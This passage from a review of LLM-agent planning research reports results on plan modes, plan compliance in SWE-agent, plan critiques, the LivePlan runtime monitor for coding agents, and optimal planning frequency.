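| | Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| | Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 25.7 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 53.7 | 58.0 | 46.0 |
| | Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 57.7 | 40.4 |
| | Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 | 43.2 |

Putting a plan in an ordinary agent's prompt made little difference to task success, raising it in six of the 12 rows and lowering it in the other six, by at most 4.4 points either way. The best ordered mode did better than putting the plan in the prompt in 11 rows, by up to 45 points.

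The paper's summary reports that DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92%, but the 92% comes from search, which had about three attempts per task. The researchers also gave the agent without a plan three attempts and let the same judge pick the best. DeepSeek then reached 52.6% on ALFWorld, so extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain. But on SWE-bench, three attempts without a plan did slightly better than search for both models tested (41.0% against 40.0%, and 30.4% against 29.6%).

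The matched programs enforce the plan's structure, but their results don't establish that agents succeed more when they stick to their plans. Hierarchical execution also calls the model more often and uses more tokens, and either could help. On ALFWorld, the hierarchical mode also had the highest success of the three ordered modes for every model, although it completed the smallest share of its planned steps. The sequential mode always completed its plans but came second in success, so a plan-completion score would have ranked the modes in the wrong order.

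### Choosing a mode for each task

Across the four benchmarks, picking the best of the four modes for each task in hindsight would have raised success by 3 to 24 points over the best single mode. As in the earlier ALFWorld comparison without search, most of this gain came from having more attempts. When Oota and colleagues ran the best single mode three times and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, the remaining advantage of picking modes in hindsight was between −2.5 and +2.7 points on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, and zero or slightly negative on WebArena. The one larger gap was 6.2 points in the share of individual steps that Gemma got right on Mind2Web, where the retries used a mode that wasn't the best for steps.

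Search was the best single mode in six of the ten comparisons, so three retries involved roughly ten runs, which gave them an unfair advantage. In the other four comparisons, the retries had fewer runs than the hindsight choice, and the gap was still only −1.0 to +2.7 points.

The agents weren't good at choosing a mode to suit the task. The researchers shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, which preserved how often it chose each mode but removed any fit between mode and task. The original choices did not do significantly better than the shuffled ones. A planning score that gave credit for choosing a suitable mode would therefore have had almost nothing to measure in these models.

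### Following an instructed plan

Liu and colleagues compared SWE-agent's compliance with the standard four-phase plan on bugs it fixed and bugs it didn't. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. Compliance was higher on fixed bugs for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear link (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini complied slightly more on the bugs it failed to fix, but not significantly (p = 0.285).

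A small p-value means that a difference is unlikely to be chance, not that it is large. The average scores under the six altered plans give a better idea of size. Each cell below has compliance on fixed bugs, then on unfixed ones:

| Plan | Devstral-small | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction removed | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
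| Validation removed | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 |
| Existing tests added | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 |
| Summary added | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 |
| Patching moved earlier | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 |
| Standard plan repeated | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

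For the first three models, the gap is at most 0.05. DeepSeek-R1's gaps are much larger, but its broken tool calls probably explain most of them. With the summary added, these errors affected most runs. A run that crashes after only reading code scores 0.34 against the five-phase plan, and R1's failed runs averaged 0.44.

The paper doesn't count such crashes under the standard plan, but they were presumably rarer there because R1's compliance was much higher. Even so, a modest number of crashes could produce a p-value of 0.032, and that result would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing four models.

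Devstral-small's result has stronger statistical support, but early endings may contribute to it too. Under five of the six altered plans, its failed runs included fewer planned and fewer unplanned phases, as would be expected if some had stopped early. GPT-5 mini's reverse tendency is consistent with its habit of skipping the reproduction test on easy bugs, which it fixes more often. Because the comparison mixes easy and hard bugs, differences in difficulty could be hiding a benefit from following the plan.

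### What happened when the plan changed

Liu and colleagues also measured how success changed with the plan, which is better evidence that plans matter. All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The drop was minor for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already had a routine similar to the plan, and largest for DeepSeek-R1.

The plan also did some harm. Depending on the model, agents fixed 11 to 34 bugs without the plan that they had failed to fix with it. Much of this was luck, since only 4 to 16 of these bugs remained after the researchers excluded those with inconsistent results across three runs of the standard plan. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test and then make repeated patches that failed it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, which it may have memorized during training.

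Removing the reproduction phase from the plan lowered task success more than removing the whole plan. GPT-5 mini followed the shortened plan more closely than the standard one (compliance rose from 0.76 to about 0.88) but fixed notably fewer bugs. Compliance measures whether an agent followed its plan, so a high score is desirable only if the plan is sound.

The effects of the other changes depended on the model:

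- **Removing validation** hurt GPT-5 mini badly. It relied on this phase to catch and correct bad patches. DeepSeek-V3, which often skipped validation anyway, lost little.
- **Adding existing tests** made little difference to Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran them. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, perhaps because long test output early in the run distracted it.
- **Adding a summary** at the end had almost no effect, except on DeepSeek-R1.
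- **Moving patching earlier** somewhat reduced success for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 fixed bugs to 196, but this small gain disappeared on the bugs with consistent results.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success for all four models, although compliance clearly rose only for DeepSeek-V3. The reminders may have helped in ways the compliance score doesn't measure, such as by stopping agents from exploring irrelevant folders.

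### Priorities that change actions but not results

An agent can respond strongly to a plan without getting better at the task. After short experiments on which record an agent looks up first, Li and colleagues let agents run 40 tasks to the end. Three models each attempted every task three times with each of two opposed plans and three times with no plan, for 1,080 episodes in total.

On the retail and airline tasks, switching the plan's priority changed the first lookup in 82 to 100% of cases on balance. Success changed by −6.7 to +5.1 points compared with no plan, and all 12 confidence intervals included or touched zero. With 13 to 15 tasks per group, these intervals are too wide to rule out a useful benefit or a real harm.

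The largest change in success rate was a drop of 19.4 points, or seven episodes, for Gemini 3.8 Flash on AgentDojo. Gemini had succeeded in all 36 episodes without a plan, so its success rate could not rise. Plans also had the weakest control over the first lookup in this group (33.3 points). In the other eight groups, success rates changed by at most 8.3 points in either direction.

There was little reason to expect a large effect on success, because the researchers had chosen tasks where either lookup could reasonably come first. The results are more informative about the measure than about planning, since they show that even complete control over an agent's first choice need not affect the outcome. But on the airline tasks, Gemini used about 50% more tokens with a plan than without one, while its success rate was 30.8% without a plan, 30.8% with one plan and 33.3% with the other.

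### Plans that mention the goal

In a sample of 946 turns from Ekne's Risk games, players gained 27% more territories on turns when their plan mentioned the final objective than on other turns (an average of 5.189 versus 4.080).

The comparison is mostly between Gemini and the other three models. If all four models played equally many turns, about 92% of the plans that mentioned the objective were Gemini's. Gemini was also better at turning attacks into territory, making six or more conquests on 38.7% of its turns, compared with 23 to 29% for the others.

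Position may also explain some of the difference, because Gemini mentioned the objective more often when it held more territories, and a player with more territories may find it easier to take others. A fairer test would compare Gemini's own turns with and without the phrase at similar points in the game. Ekne presents the difference as evidence, but not proof, that keeping the goal in view helps.

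### Improving the plan

Sun and colleagues tested whether improving a plan by the criteria used to score it also improves results. Their critique experiment, mentioned earlier for GPT-4o on τ²-bench, covered three models and 200 tasks from each of two tool-use benchmarks, τ²-bench and ToolSandbox. Each model worked without a plan, with its own first plan, and with a revision it wrote after Gemini 3 Pro criticized that plan using the Agent Planning Benchmark's criteria.

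The ToolSandbox results below are the average similarity between the agent's trajectory and a reference, from 0 to 100. The τ²-bench results are the average task reward, from 0 to 1. The last column gives the percentage of plans that passed the planning benchmark, before and after revision.

| Test | Model | No plan | First plan | Revised plan | Plans that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5 → 84.5 |
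| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5 → 88.0 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5 → 92.0 |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0 → 65.5 |
| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5 → 62.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0 → 83.5 |

Plan scores and results rose together in all six rows. The models, tools and settings did not change, so the revision very likely caused the improvement.

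This shows that the help worked, but it only modestly supports the score. Gemini 3 Pro was a stronger model than those it advised, and its comments might have helped just as much without the benchmark's criteria. The gains in pass rate also don't match the gains in results well. On ToolSandbox, GPT-4o's pass rate rose by 23 points and Qwen's by 12.5, but Qwen's results improved more. Validating the score would require showing that the tasks whose plans improved most also had the largest gains in results. A comparison with general advice from the same critic would show what the criteria add.

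### Correcting an agent as it works

LivePlan, released in August 2026, monitors a coding agent during its run and intervenes when it detects signs of trouble. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. They built it on SWE-agent and used the same phases as in their compliance study.

Before the agent takes each action, a program in LivePlan checks for ten problems without calling a language model. LivePlan blocks the action and adds advice to the prompt if the agent is about to patch before finding the bug, submit without a patch, or submit an unvalidated patch, or if it is stuck in a loop of thoughts or actions. For milder problems, such as spending a long time in one phase or repeating an earlier action, it allows the action and adds advice for the next step. The advice is either a fixed message or a suggestion from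 a stronger model. To avoid stalling the run, LivePlan limits how many times in a row it can block the agent.

The researchers compared LivePlan with three alternatives on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In the first, the monitor gave only fixed messages. In the second, the stronger model gave advice every five steps, with no monitor. The third was SAGE, an earlier method in which the stronger model studies a first run and writes a new plan for a second run. The table gives success rates in percent.

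| Agent's model | No help | SAGE | Monitor with fixed messages | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan raised success by 5.0 to 11.2 points for the same three models.

The monitor with fixed messages is the best test of the planning signals because it involves no stronger model. It raised success rates by 1.7 to 5.8 points. An agent's success rate can vary by about that much between identical sets of runs, but the change was positive for all three models. Combining the monitor with the stronger model's advice added 2.3 to 5.3 points over advice at fixed intervals. The signals therefore seem useful for deciding when to step in, but the stronger model's advice contributed more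 for DeepSeek and Gemini.

These gains don't validate a planning score, because several of the ten signals, such as repeating an action, may have little to do with planning. Liu and colleagues also report that agents followed the standard plan more closely with LivePlan, but this is partly because the system blocks some of the actions that would break the plan. A cleaner test would run the monitor without letting it intervene and check whether the runs it flags early fail more often than other runs by the same agent on equally hard bugs. The bugs should come from repositories that weren't used to design the rules.

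The SAGE results include another example of the harm a bad plan can do. In one run, the new plan called for adding code to a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and stopped without writing a patch, although it had fixed the same bug without help.

### Whether more planning is better

In a study first released in September 2025, Paglieri and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B did best at intermediate planning frequencies in both Crafter and the graph search. Across 100 random starts in each, planning before every action used the most tokens and did worse. Anyone who uses a score that rises with the amount of planning assumes that more planning is better, which was not true for this model in these tests.

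Their explanation is that an agent should make a new plan only when the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

V is the future reward the agent can expect under a plan. The costs are the text the agent has to generate, the time it takes, and the disruption from changing course. The researchers model the disruption as

C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q),

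where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. Frequent planning does little harm if the plans are excellent, but an agent with mediocre plans will keep switching between them. This is a way of thinking about the trade-off, and the agent doesn't calculate any of it.

A simple correlation can miss a relationship in which success peaks at a medium amount of planning. If success is 30% at a low planning frequency, 50% at a medium one and 30% at a high one, and the three frequencies are evenly spaced, the correlation between frequency and success is zero. Evaluators should therefore plot success against the amount of planning before concluding that the two are unrelated.

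Paglieri and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 Crafter games played by the larger one. They trained one version on the larger model's plans and actions, and another on the actions alone. The version trained with plans learned to imitate the games better. With reinforcement learning, it also improved faster and reached the game's harder goals more consistently.

When people wrote plans for the trained agent, it collected diamonds, which it couldn't do without their help. This worked only after reinforcement learning, not after imitation alone. A better plan can therefore improve results a good deal once an agent has learned to use one, although the human plans may also have supplied knowledge of the game that the agent lacked.
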